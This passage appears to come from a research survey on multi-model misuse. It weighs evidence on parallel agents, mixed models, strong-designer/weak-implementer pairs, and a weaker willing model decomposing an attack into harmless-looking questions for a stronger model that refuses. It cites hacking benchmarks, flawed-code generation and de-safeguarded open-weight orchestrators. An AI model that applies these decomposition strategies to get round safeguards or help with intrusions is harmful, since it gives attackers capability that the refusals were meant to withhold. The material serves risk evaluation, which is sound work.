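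The independent teams also had no way to choose between answers, since the final step joined the outputs without comparing them. An attacker who can test each copy's exploit would keep one that works, so the figure of 17.2 is a poor measure of the danger from many parallel attempts.

Dividing a task can also deprive agents of information that a single model would have. Akay and colleagues had a separate agent running a cheaper model read each of about eleven long documents, and a stronger model combine the findings. The team scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 32.8 for a single agent that searched all the documents and 68.0 for a single model that received their full text at once. The team cost 38% as much as the full-text approach. For someone who can't afford the full-text approach, or whose material is too long for it, the team improves on the single searching agent.

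There is less evidence from hacking tasks. The penetration-testing survey describes D-CIPHER, a system of three agents that used the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system solved 19.0% of one set of challenges, and 14.0% without its planning agent. Removing that agent also removed the planning step, so one agent that made its own plan might have done as well as the full system.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built hacking agents of increasing complexity and tested them on 30 web-security challenges. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, solved 19, about as many as the specialised agents, and struggled with the same kinds of challenge. This suggests that elaborate arrangements of agents no longer add much, but 30 challenges are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Liu and Han calculate that even a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point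 difference only about half the time.

### Models that make different mistakes

Copies of a model share its weaknesses, but a different model may have different ones. The security company XBOW (2025) describes a hacking agent that alternates between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini within one conversation. Each model receives the other's earlier replies as if they were its own. XBOW found that some challenges suit Sonnet and others suit Gemini. If a challenge needs five good ideas, one model may easily produce three of them and the other model the remaining two, so neither is likely to produce all five alone.

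A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each model has a 90% chance per try of finding an idea of the kind it is good at and a 30% chance of finding any other, and every idea gets two tries. If the models take one try each, they find any given idea with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.7) = 93%, and all five with probability 0.93⁵, or about 70%. If one model takes both tries, the model that is good at three of the ideas finds all five with probability 0.99³ × 0.51², or about 25%, and the other model with probability 13%. If both models work separately, using twice as many tries in total, the chance that at least one finds all five is about 35%.

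Alternating between the models does better here than running them separately because neither model has to find every idea. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that a wrong idea does no harm. Models often share mistakes, so real gains should be smaller.

Experiments outside hacking support the idea. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind the software benchmark, switched between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and got higher scores than with either alone. This cost about 30 cents per task, between the costs of the two models. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tested agents that investigate cyberattacks for defenders. In one setup, o1, a more expensive reasoning model, took every fifth step and GPT-4o took the rest. Mixtures like this did better than a single model, and the gains were larger when the stronger model was better.

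Mixing models can also lower the success rate. If all five ideas in the example suit the same model, that model finds all five on its own 0.99⁵ = 95% of the time, but only 70% of the time if it alternates with the other model, which uses up turns that the better-suited model would have used well. A weaker partner therefore raises the success rate only if it is good at something the stronger model is not, or will do something the stronger model refuses to do. It may also be worth including because it is cheap to run.

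A strong partner can be worse than a weak one. In *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet guide a tiny model with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. In 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics, programming and route planning, the pair scored lower than two copies of the tiny model. On programming, for example, GPT-4o with Qwen-2.5-0.5B solved 20% of the problems, while two copies of Qwen solved 26%.

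Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tiny models' inability to use complex guidance. The evidence is weak, since those percentages represent 10 and 13 problems out of 50. The tiny models are also far less capable than the open-weight models an attacker could download today, so the result is more a warning about extreme differences in ability than a prediction about current pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of weaker and stronger models on web browsing. With central coordination, mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2.0 points above, a gain they attribute largely to the teams' stronger members. Mixing probably does worse under central coordination because the task then depends on every agent's part, while agents that debate and vote can overrule a poor answer.

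In all three developers' model families, centrally coordinated teams did better when the stronger model was used for the workers rather than the orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a team with a weaker orchestrator and stronger workers scored 0.42, while a team of only the stronger model scored 0.32.

### Telling the three gains apart

An evaluator can separate the gains by changing one thing at a time, in four setups: one model in a minimal harness, the same model in the full harness, a team of copies in that harness, and the mixed team. The total gain then divides into three parts:

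(full harness − minimal harness) + (copies − full harness) + (mixed team − copies).

Each term is a success rate. The team of copies should use whichever model makes the better team, so that a stronger member's ability doesn't count as a gain from mixing.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the tasks, the tools, the stopping rule, the number of attempts and the budget for each task. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) applies this principle to switching models mid-conversation. It compares a conversation that one model began and another finished with one that the second model handled throughout. The task is the same in both, so they differ only in which model wrote the earlier turns.

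A fixed harness can still favour one model over another, as OpenCode did in Liu and Han's tests. A mixture may do well in one harness only because it includes a model that suits that harness, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison in a second one.

Each setup also needs a rerun to show how much results change by chance. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The four widely used hacking benchmarks in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) have 240 challenges in total, so even a test that combined them could easily miss a 5-point gain from mixing models.

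The budget needs particular care when the models differ in price. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* caps each attempt at $3, and under such a limit a team that includes a cheaper model can take more steps. A second comparison at equal token counts would show whether the gain comes from mixing models or from the extra steps.

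## A stronger designer with a weaker implementer

A natural way to divide a task between unequal models is to have the stronger one work out what to do and the weaker one do it. Often only a small part of a task needs difficult thinking and the rest is long but routine, so a little work from the stronger model might help a lot. How much it helps depends on how much of the difficulty the designer can deal with in advance.

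### What a design settles and what it leaves open

A designer chooses a method, orders the steps, specifies the interfaces between the parts, and provides tests for each part. Interfaces matter most when several agents work at once. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes software-building runs at the coding company Cursor in which designers that were unaware of each other planned the same component in different ways. One run produced 54 software packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. A better-coordinated run needed nine packages in total.

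The implementer has to handle whatever the designer did not foresee, such as errors and facts about a particular machine or dataset, and decide what to do when the plan fails. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) gives a harmless example in which an agent had to fit peaks to spectroscopy data. GPT-5.6 Sol began the task and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B took over. When Qwen took over 30% of the way through Sol's solution, Sol had inspected the data but did not yet understand the horizontal axis, and Qwen failed because it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system. Qwen succeeded when it took over at 45%, after Sol had found and checked the right conversion.

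An explanation of the work so far greatly helps the model that continues it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model begin software repairs from a set of 500 and a weaker one finish them. The weaker model always received the files that the stronger one had edited, but the researchers varied what else it received. The table shows the gap recovered, averaged over seven handover points.

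| What the weaker model received | Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files and a full record of the work | 50% | 79% |
| Edited files and a summary by the stronger model | 56% | 72% |
| Edited files only | 28% | 53% |

With only the files, the weaker models also took 1.6 and 2.0 times as many steps as with the summary, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already found. The summary is the closest of these to a written design, and it worked about as well as the full record. However, it doesn't test a design alone, because the files already contained some of the stronger model's implementation.

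### A step-by-step model

Suppose a task needs one correct design followed by n implementation steps, all of which have to work. If the design is correct with probability d and each step succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability

d × sⁿ.

Suppose the stronger model produces a correct design 80% of the time and the weaker one 10%. They differ less in implementation, where the stronger model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and the weaker one 90%. If the stronger model designs and the weaker one implements four steps, the pair's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 52%. The table gives the results for four steps and for twenty, with some variations.

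| Arrangement | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 65% | 29% |
| Weaker model alone | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Stronger designer, weaker implementer | 52% | 9.7% |
| The pair, losing one correct design in ten at the handover | 47% | 8.8% |
| The pair with that loss, if the designer fixes half of the implementer's errors | 59% | 26% |
| Stronger model alone, fixing half of its own errors | 72% | 48% |

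At both lengths, the basic pair succeeds eight times as often as the weaker model alone, because the designer raises the chance of a correct design from 10% to 80% and changes nothing else. But compared with the stronger model, the pair does worse as the task gets longer, because the implementer's extra errors accumulate. The pair closes 78% of the gap between the two models with four steps, but only 31% with twenty. An evaluator who reported only the ratio to the weaker model would miss this decline.

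The implementer will also misunderstand some correct designs. If it misunderstands one in ten, the pair's success rate falls by a tenth however long the task is, because the design is handed over only once.

Sending errors back to the designer has a much larger effect on long tasks, because it helps at every step. Suppose the designer learns of half of the implementer's failed steps and fixes them. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is the stronger model's own rate. On twenty-step tasks, this nearly triples the pair's success rate, from 8.8% to 26%. However, the stronger model working alone might also find and fix half of its own errors, and would then complete 48%. A fair comparison has to give both arrangements the same chance to correct mistakes.

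It may be optimistic to assume that half of the errors get fixed. Ganz and colleagues also had the weaker model start and the stronger one take over. The stronger model recovered 47% of the gap for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair when it received the full record of the weaker model's work. The Claude handover cost $1.61 per task, more than twice the $0.72 for using the stronger model from the start. The stronger model recovered more (64% and 84%) when it received the edited files without the record, which suggests that the weaker model's reasoning had misled it. The stronger model was new to the task, so a designer returning to its own plan might do better.

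The formula also treats all steps as equally difficult. In a real task, most steps may be easy and one may be beyond the implementer. If the implementer can never complete one of the twenty steps, the pair fails the task unless the designer solves that step in the design.

A more detailed design can make the implementer's steps easier. If the extra detail raises the weaker model's success rate from 90% to 94% per step, the basic pair completes 23% of the twenty-step tasks instead of 9.7%. But if the stronger model keeps adding detail to the design of a program, it eventually writes the program itself and has done most of the implementation too.

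### Why the stronger model sets the ceiling

In every version of this calculation, the pair does worse than the stronger model would alone with the same chances to correct errors. Whatever the exact probabilities, if the stronger model is at least as likely to succeed at every step, using it in place of the implementer at any step cannot lower the overall chance of success. So an attacker has no use for a weaker partner if the stronger model is better at everything, willing to do all of it, and affordable.

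A weaker partner can therefore help only if it will do what the stronger model refuses to do, lowers the cost or increases the scale of the work, or is better at some things. In the last case, the other model is stronger only on average.

The argument also assumes that a model's chance of success at each step doesn't depend on which model did the earlier ones. Switching models could raise that chance if the new model notices a mistake that the first would have kept building on, or lower it if the new model struggles with work it didn't produce.

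### Whether the stronger model is better at every step

More capable models do not always write more useful plans. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) changed only the author of the plan. The implementer was always Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, which attempted 500 software repairs in Claude Code.

| Author of the plan | Repairs solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
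| The implementer itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the full 15-point difference between no plan and the best plan to plan quality. But the implementer gained 5.4 points just from writing its own plan, so the stronger designer's contribution is closer to 9.6 points. That is still a considerable gain, since the designers changed no code. The comparison doesn't include Opus or Sonnet doing the repairs alone in the same harness, so it can't show how close the pair came to the stronger model's own performance.

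Opus was the more capable model overall, yet Sonnet's plans worked slightly better. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may have relied on abilities that a small implementer lacks, while Sonnet's may have been more explicit. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The weak result for Qwen3-Coder-480B is more surprising, because the model is sixteen times the implementer's size and its plans improved on the implementer's own by only one point.

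Some of a designer's advantage may also be a habit that a small model can learn. After further training on 576 successful repairs that included planning, the same implementer solved 55.8% with its own plans, about as many as it had solved with plans from Opus.

Directing other agents may require different strengths from solving problems alone. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed failures in four kinds of agent team. They attributed 32.4% of the failures to the agents that carried out the work and most of the rest to the orchestrator, which supports putting the better model in charge. But they also found that models known for long reasoning often failed as orchestrators despite excelling at isolated tasks, and they blamed pressure on the limited context window. An evaluator who picks the designer by its solo score could therefore underestimate what the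 best pair can do.

Li and colleagues found some evidence of pairs exceeding the ceiling on the implementation side. They tested one-time handovers on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. A small detector model monitored the stronger model's work and transferred the task to the weaker model once the rest seemed manageable for it, on average about 27% to 41% of the way through. The table gives the share of tasks solved for three of their stronger models. Alone, Qwen3.8-27B solved 29.2% and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 60.2%.

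| Model that began the task | Alone | Qwen3.8-27B finished | GPT-5.6 Luna finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.3% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.5% | 61.9% | 73.5% |

With Qwen as the implementer, the ceiling held for all three models and for the other two in the study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Qwen came close to the ceiling even though it solved few tasks alone. After Sol's start, for example, it recovered 80% of the gap. With Luna as the implementer, four of the five pairs beat their stronger member. This pattern makes sense if a much weaker implementer has few strengths to add, while one nearly as good as the designer can be better at some of the remaining work.

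The size of these gains is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 with Luna solved ten more tasks than Opus alone, but Li and colleagues report two solo scores for GLM-5.3, 61.1% and 69.0%, that differ by nine tasks at almost the same cost. The gains across four pairs are more convincing than the gain in any one pair.

The reason for the gains is also unclear. Luna may have been better at testing and finishing the work, or any new model might have caught mistakes that the first no longer detected. Testing a handoff from Opus to a fresh copy of Opus would help separate these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include that control.

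*AgentBaton* also tests a handover that gives the weaker model more than a design. Li and colleagues look for a point at which the stronger model has already produced a substantial part of the work and received some feedback on it, so that mostly local repairs and checks remain. An implementer starting from a written plan would have much more to do.

Web tasks provide weaker evidence that models have different strengths. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tried every combination of GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as designer and implementer. On tasks that no agent had solved without a separate planning step, mixed pairs generally did better than one model in both roles. Agents might have solved some of those tasks just by retrying, but that would help mixed and same-model pairs alike.

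### Cost and scale

A pair that stays below the ceiling can still be the better choice on a limited budget. In the twenty-step example, the stronger model alone succeeds 29% of the time and the basic pair 9.7%. If the pair costs a quarter as much, the same money buys four independent attempts, with a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. This helps only if failed attempts do no harm and the attacker can recognise a success.

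Savings of that size are realistic. On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 cost $9.91 per task when it worked alone and $2.92 when Luna took over. Across all pairs and two benchmarks, handovers reduced costs by an average of 65.9%.

The best-known example of a saving comes from Cursor, which sells coding agents and so has a commercial interest in the result. In July 2026, Lin reported runs in which teams of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in a different programming language. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor's "planners" designed and delegated the work, so they were both designers and orchestrators. Its "workers" were implementers. Cursor graded the results on a large set of database queries that the agents had never seen.

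After four hours, the four model combinations in Cursor's newest harness had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four later reached 100%. Their costs differed far more. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the total costs, including those of two solo runs that Cursor graded only informally.

| Designer | Implementer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
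| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (solo) | none | $5,153 |
| Claude Fable 5 (solo) | none | $20,057 |

Implementers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. When Opus designed and Composer implemented, Opus accounted for a small fraction of the tokens but about two-thirds of the cost. All the Composer implementers together cost $411, compared with $9,373 for the implementers in the GPT-5.5 run.

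Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need a frontier model, such as the original division of the work and the main design decisions. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Cursor did not run Composer alone, so nobody knows how much of the design work Composer could have done itself. According to The Decoder, Composer performs about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so although it is cheap, it is hardly a weak implementer. Every combination eventually passed all the tests, so the final scores can't show whether one designer was better than another.

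The harness also mattered more than the choice of models. In Cursor's older harness, the same combinations passed between 11% and 77% of the tests by the four-hour limit, and Cursor had to pause one combination before its second hour because the agents kept making conflicting changes.

Claude Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8 did, but its implementers used several times as many as Opus 4.8's, and its run cost two-thirds more overall. Shorter plans may have left more for the implementers to work out, although a single run of each kind can't establish that.

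For an attacker, scale may matter more than the price of a single task, because many implementers can use the same design. In the twenty-step example, a weaker model that tries ten times to carry out one design from the stronger model has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If it tries ten times with one design of its own, the chance is 7.3%. More retries can never raise these figures above 80% and 10%, the chances that the design is correct. Retries therefore make up for a poor implementer much better than for a poor designer, and an attacker who can run a weaker model as often as they like may need the stronger one only briefly.

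### How much the implementer's ability matters

If implementation is routine enough, a much weaker model should do it almost as well as a stronger one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result of this kind. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters planned the work and delegated web searches, calculations and file reading to implementers. On GAIA, a set of questions that require such tools, the team scored 23.0 with implementers of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion.

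That flat result depended on the orchestrator reasoning at length before acting. When Żywot and colleagues switched this reasoning off, the scores fell to 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3, and the smallest implementers did clearly worse than the others. They conclude that the designer limits such teams more than the implementers do.

Another explanation is that the implementers had little left to do. Reasoning reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. In the step-by-step model, a pair with only one implementation step does 95% as well as the stronger model alone, so the implementer's weakness would have little effect. The 8-billion-parameter model also scored 21.8 by itself when it reasoned and used the tools directly, so little of the team's score can be attributed to the implementers.

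The study offers less support for using a larger designer. When every agent reasoned, teams with a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored between 21.2 and 23.6, while a team of only 8-billion-parameter models scored 24.8. More reasoning at the design stage helped, but the size of the model doing it made little difference. All these models are small by current standards and failed about three-quarters of the questions, so the result applies more to short tasks with well-defined parts than to long ones in which each step depends on the last.

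### Hard steps after the handover

Splitting a task into design and implementation works best when the difficult part comes first. If hard steps keep coming up during implementation, the weaker model has to handle them without the stronger one's help.

Handing over too early can be worse than no help. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 69.7% alone. When it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the way through Sol's usual run, with the conversation so far in its context, it solved 64.0%. When it received the same history as a log file instead, it solved 69.7%, the same as it did alone. When it took over 75% of the way through, with the conversation in its context, it solved 83.2%.

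The right moment to hand over also depends on the task. The detector in Li and colleagues' study triggered the handover roughly 56% to 69% of the way through Terminal-Bench tasks, much later than on DeepSWE. Stronger models were poor at choosing the moment themselves. After Li and colleagues described the signs of a good handover point to them, Kimi K3 never handed over on DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 handed over on 6 of 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over on all 113. Sol's timing was poor, since the pair solved 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 68.1% for Sol alone.

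Ganz and colleagues tested what happens when essential information arrives late. In 535 conversations, a user revealed a task's requirements one at a time, so neither model could solve it until the last requirement was known. When Claude Opus 4.7 began and Haiku 4.5 finished, the pair recovered 31% of the gap. In the opposite order, the pair recovered 86%, because the stronger model then saw the complete task. On 200 questions that required long web searches, a stronger GPT model followed by a weaker one recovered 57%, and the opposite order recovered 96%.

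These results reverse the pattern from software repair, where the stronger model helped more at the start. A repair task comes with a description of the problem and the relevant code, so the stronger model can see most of the difficulty early. When the facts that determine the method emerge only during the work, the designer has to guess some of them in advance.

Even when the plan is good, the implementer may not follow it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 runs of programming agents and found that plans clearly affected success but agents often struggled to keep to them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that replacing a general-purpose way of carrying out plans with execution software built for each type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% in a simulated household and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Some of the loss at a handover therefore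 comes from the harness, which an attacker could fix without finding a better model.

### Evidence from dangerous tasks

No system card, AISI report or research paper published by early December 2026 appears to test this arrangement directly on a dangerous task with models from different generations. In such a test, a newer model would produce the design, an older one would implement it, and each would also attempt the same tasks alone. The closest evidence comes from hacking challenges and simulated networks, mostly with models of the same generation.

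*D-CIPHER* (2025), which describes the three-agent hacking system from the penetration-testing survey, comes closest to a direct test. The designer could explore a challenge by running commands but could not use the tools for creating files or analysing programs, so it had to delegate most of the work. Each implementer started with no memory of earlier ones and returned a short summary. The researchers ran the system on 200 challenges with the same model in every role, then replaced the implementer with a weaker model from the same developer.

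| Designer | Same model implements | Weaker implementer | Result with the weaker implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | GPT-4o mini | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5% | GPT-4o mini | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 3.0% |

Four of the five pairs fell below the ceiling, and the Gemini result differs from it by a single challenge. The Sonnet and Haiku pair did slightly worse than Sonnet implementing without a designer, which solved 14.0%, and was only slightly cheaper, at $0.33 per solved challenge against $0.36. Adding Haiku therefore had almost no benefit for someone with full use of Sonnet.

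But the experiment can't show how much Sonnet's designs helped Haiku, because it didn't test Haiku alone. That is the relevant comparison for an attacker who can get only designs from the stronger model. Solving 13% would be a large uplift if Haiku would have solved 3% by itself, but the designs would have added almost nothing if it would have solved 12%.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) paired o1, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o in a simulated company network. After each task, o1 received a summary and a full log of commands and results, revised its plan, and sent GPT-4o a new task with all the context needed to carry it out. This shows how much information a designer may need from its implementer, and it resembles the version of the step-by-step model in which errors return to the designer. The paper doesn't give scores for each model alone or for other pairs, so it can't show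 how much the division of labour contributed.

*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) also simulates an attacker that pairs a larger designer with a smaller implementer. Its other language-model teams use a different, security-trained model in both roles, so comparing the teams would not separate the effect of pairing unequal models from the effect of the security training.

A human expert can stand in for a very strong designer. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi et al. (2026) had an offensive-security specialist solve simulated attack scenarios by hand and divide them into subtasks. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, attempted the scenarios with either the expert's subtasks or their own. A panel of judges diagnosed the main cause of failure in each run. In one of the two scenarios, the panel most often blamed planning or error recovery for all four models, even when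 they had the expert's subtasks. Apparently, the models still had to plan within each subtask, even when the task was divided well. These diagnoses don't measure success rates, so the models may still have got further with the expert's help.

Handovers also seem to be a weak point of current hacking systems. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) found that, among 13 open-source penetration-testing systems, a single agent did better than most teams. The paper attributes this partly to the teams' poor division of roles and poor communication.

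A direct test could also help explain why GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's simulated attack. If the model has trouble sustaining a long plan, a stronger model's design should help it get further, but if it lacks a hacking skill, the design will help only if it supplies what the model is missing.

In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) tested 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialist models in a system that manages energy use in buildings. They ran each pairing on 53 test cases in three modes, for 3,975 runs in all. A similarly thorough comparison on hacking tasks, with each model also tested alone, would show which pairs exceed the ceiling and how much the designer adds to each implementer.

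Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from ordinary software development. It shows convincingly that a stronger model's plan can raise a weaker model's success rate, by about ten points in Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, and that a partly finished solution can raise it much more. These results should apply best to dangerous work that resembles programming, such as developing an exploit on the attacker's own machine, where the implementer can test each attempt and try again.

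These results are a poor guide to an attack on an unfamiliar network. The attacker learns about the network during the attack, as in the conversations with late requirements, where a strong start recovered only 31% of the gap. A mistake may also alert a defender, whereas a coding agent can usually undo its mistakes. The evidence is even weaker for chemical and biological tasks, because the implementer of a laboratory step is usually a person, and the trial with 153 novices showed that a written answer can be far from completed work.

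Ordinary software tests also leave out the possibility that a stronger model with working safeguards will refuse to provide a design for a dangerous task. The weaker model in these tests always receives a complete design, so in that respect the results show the most an attacker could expect from this arrangement.

The gap between designer and implementer may also be smaller in practice than in many of these experiments. On DeepSWE, the open-weight GLM-5.3 alone solved 61.1% of the tasks (the lower of its two scores), while Claude Opus 5 solved 67.3%. A stronger designer can therefore give such an implementer little help with ordinary programming. It can probably help more with hacking, where open-weight models trail by six to seven months.

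## A weaker willing model directing a stronger one that refuses

A stronger model that refuses to design an attack may still answer ordinary technical questions, and a weaker model can use the answers to cause harm. The weaker model acts as the orchestrator and pursues the harmful goal, sending the stronger model only questions that are harmless by themselves.

The consultant's refusals can work exactly as its developer intended, whereas a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards so that the model itself produces something harmful. The consultant's answers become harmful only when the orchestrator combines them, usually on a computer that the consultant's developer cannot observe.

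A stronger model that only answers separate questions can contribute less than one that designs the plan. Because it doesn't know the whole task, it can't correct the plan or notice that the weaker model is asking the wrong question, so the weaker model has to do the planning. The arrangement can help only if the task has difficult parts that are harmless by themselves, and if the weaker model can identify those parts and use the answers.

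### The first demonstration

Jones and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2024, in a paper that a machine-learning conference published the following year. They describe the attacker formally. The attacker has a set of models, M, and each model m in the set turns a prompt x into an output m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if an output o is the harmful result that the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. On turn n, the attacker looks at the record of all earlier turns, chooses a model and a prompt, and receives

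oₙ = mₙ(xₙ).

The attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N turns without success. If M contains one model, or copies of one model, the attack is ordinary misuse of a single model.

Under this definition, every output of the stronger model can have r(o) = 0 and still be essential, because the attacker can include it in a later prompt to the weaker model. The definition also lets an attacker who could write the harmful output unaided win trivially, by asking any model to copy it. Jones and colleagues therefore consider attackers who need the models, either because the misuse has to run automatically or because the models are better at the task than people are. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

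The published version adds a definition of safety. Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it can't complete the task by itself, which is what developers usually test for. They reject calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful output. By that standard, a spell-checker would be unsafe because it corrects harmful text like any other, and a new frontier model would be safe even if it gave existing open-weight models dangerous new abilities.

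Their largest gains in programming came in writing code with a deliberate security flaw. The test had 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 tasks. A person decided in advance how to divide the work. One of three Claude 3 models did the ordinary programming, and one of five open-weight models did the harmful part.

As controls, each model also attempted the whole task at once and, separately, did both parts of the divided task. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

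| Weaker model | Whole task at once | Both parts of the divided task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus refused every time in both controls. In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B and Opus together reached 43%, while neither model reached 4% alone. That was also the most favourable of the five results. Mixtral, for example, gained only 6 points.

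Llama 2 70B scored low partly because it refused 46% of requests for the whole task. But when it did both parts of the divided task itself, it refused only 3% and still solved almost nothing, so it also lacked the skill. The experiment didn't include a helpful-only version of Opus, so it can't show how much of Opus's ability the pairs obtained.

In a test of 130 hacking-script tasks, the weaker model chose what to ask the stronger one. Mixtral solved 14 tasks (10.8%) alone and 28 (21.5%) with Opus. When Mixtral answered its own questions, it solved only 8.5%, so the gain came from Opus's answers. Mistral 7B solved 2.3% alone and 5.4% with Opus. Both weaker models had to choose all their questions at the start, before seeing any answers, so a model that could ask follow-up questions might have gained more.

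The same control gives a different result on manipulative posts aimed at a simulated reader. Mistral 7B scored 47% when it attempted the task in one piece, 68% when it divided the task and did every part itself, and 72% with Opus. Dividing the task accounted for 21 of the 25 percentage points gained.

Jones and colleagues expect combinations to become more dangerous as models improve, but their evidence for a trend is weak. Four of the five weaker models did best on the flawed code when paired with Opus, the strongest Claude 3 model, but the differences were mostly small. Llama 2 70B solved 39.0% with Haiku, the least capable Claude 3 model, and 42.7% with Opus, and each figure has an uncertainty of almost 3 points.

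The trend among the weaker models partly reflects willingness. The two small Llama models did worst, and they refused 45% and 84% of the time even when working with Opus.

Opus also wrote the programming and hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks vary less than tasks written by people. The tasks may also have suited Opus as a partner. GPT-4 judged the programs by reading them. Expert judges for all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help.

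Errors in GPT-4's judgements are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could explain some of the smaller differences. In another experiment, on explicit images, the researchers rated the images themselves instead of using GPT-4, without knowing how each one had been made. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the success rate rose from 2% to 30%.

### Measuring uplift from consultation

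*Divide, Consult, Conquer*, which a team at Microsoft released in September 2026, gives the orchestrator much more freedom. The orchestrator runs commands, keeps notes and consults the stronger model when it gets stuck. The four orchestrators were open-weight models with 12 to 31 billion parameters, modified to no longer refuse. The consultants for the hacking tasks were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is itself a capable attacker. It completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

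The researchers ran four conditions, with up to three attempts per task in each.

| Condition | What the model received | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frontier | The stronger model got the whole task, with only its provider's safeguards | To show that it can solve the task |
| Aligned frontier | The stronger model also got strict instructions to refuse offensive hacking | To show that it refuses under this policy |
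| Harness only | The weaker model got the whole task and the full harness, but no consultant | To show what it can do alone |
| Assisted | The weaker model got the same harness and a consultant | To measure what consultation adds |

The consultant followed the same strict instructions as in the aligned condition. It had no memory of earlier questions and no access to the target.

A task became a candidate only if the stronger model solved it in the raw condition and refused it in the aligned condition, and the weaker model failed it in the harness-only condition. For weaker model m, stronger model f and benchmark B, uplift is then

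U(m, f, B) = candidates solved with consultation / all candidates.

This is the gap recovered, calculated only on the candidates.

The hacking tasks came from two benchmarks. The team used a version of CyBench with 43 capture-the-flag tasks. BountyBench is based on known vulnerabilities in real software, and the team could score 43 of its tasks. A BountyBench exploit counts only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails after the official fix is applied. The table shows how many candidates each orchestrator recovered.

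| Orchestrator | CyBench with GPT-5.5 | CyBench with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
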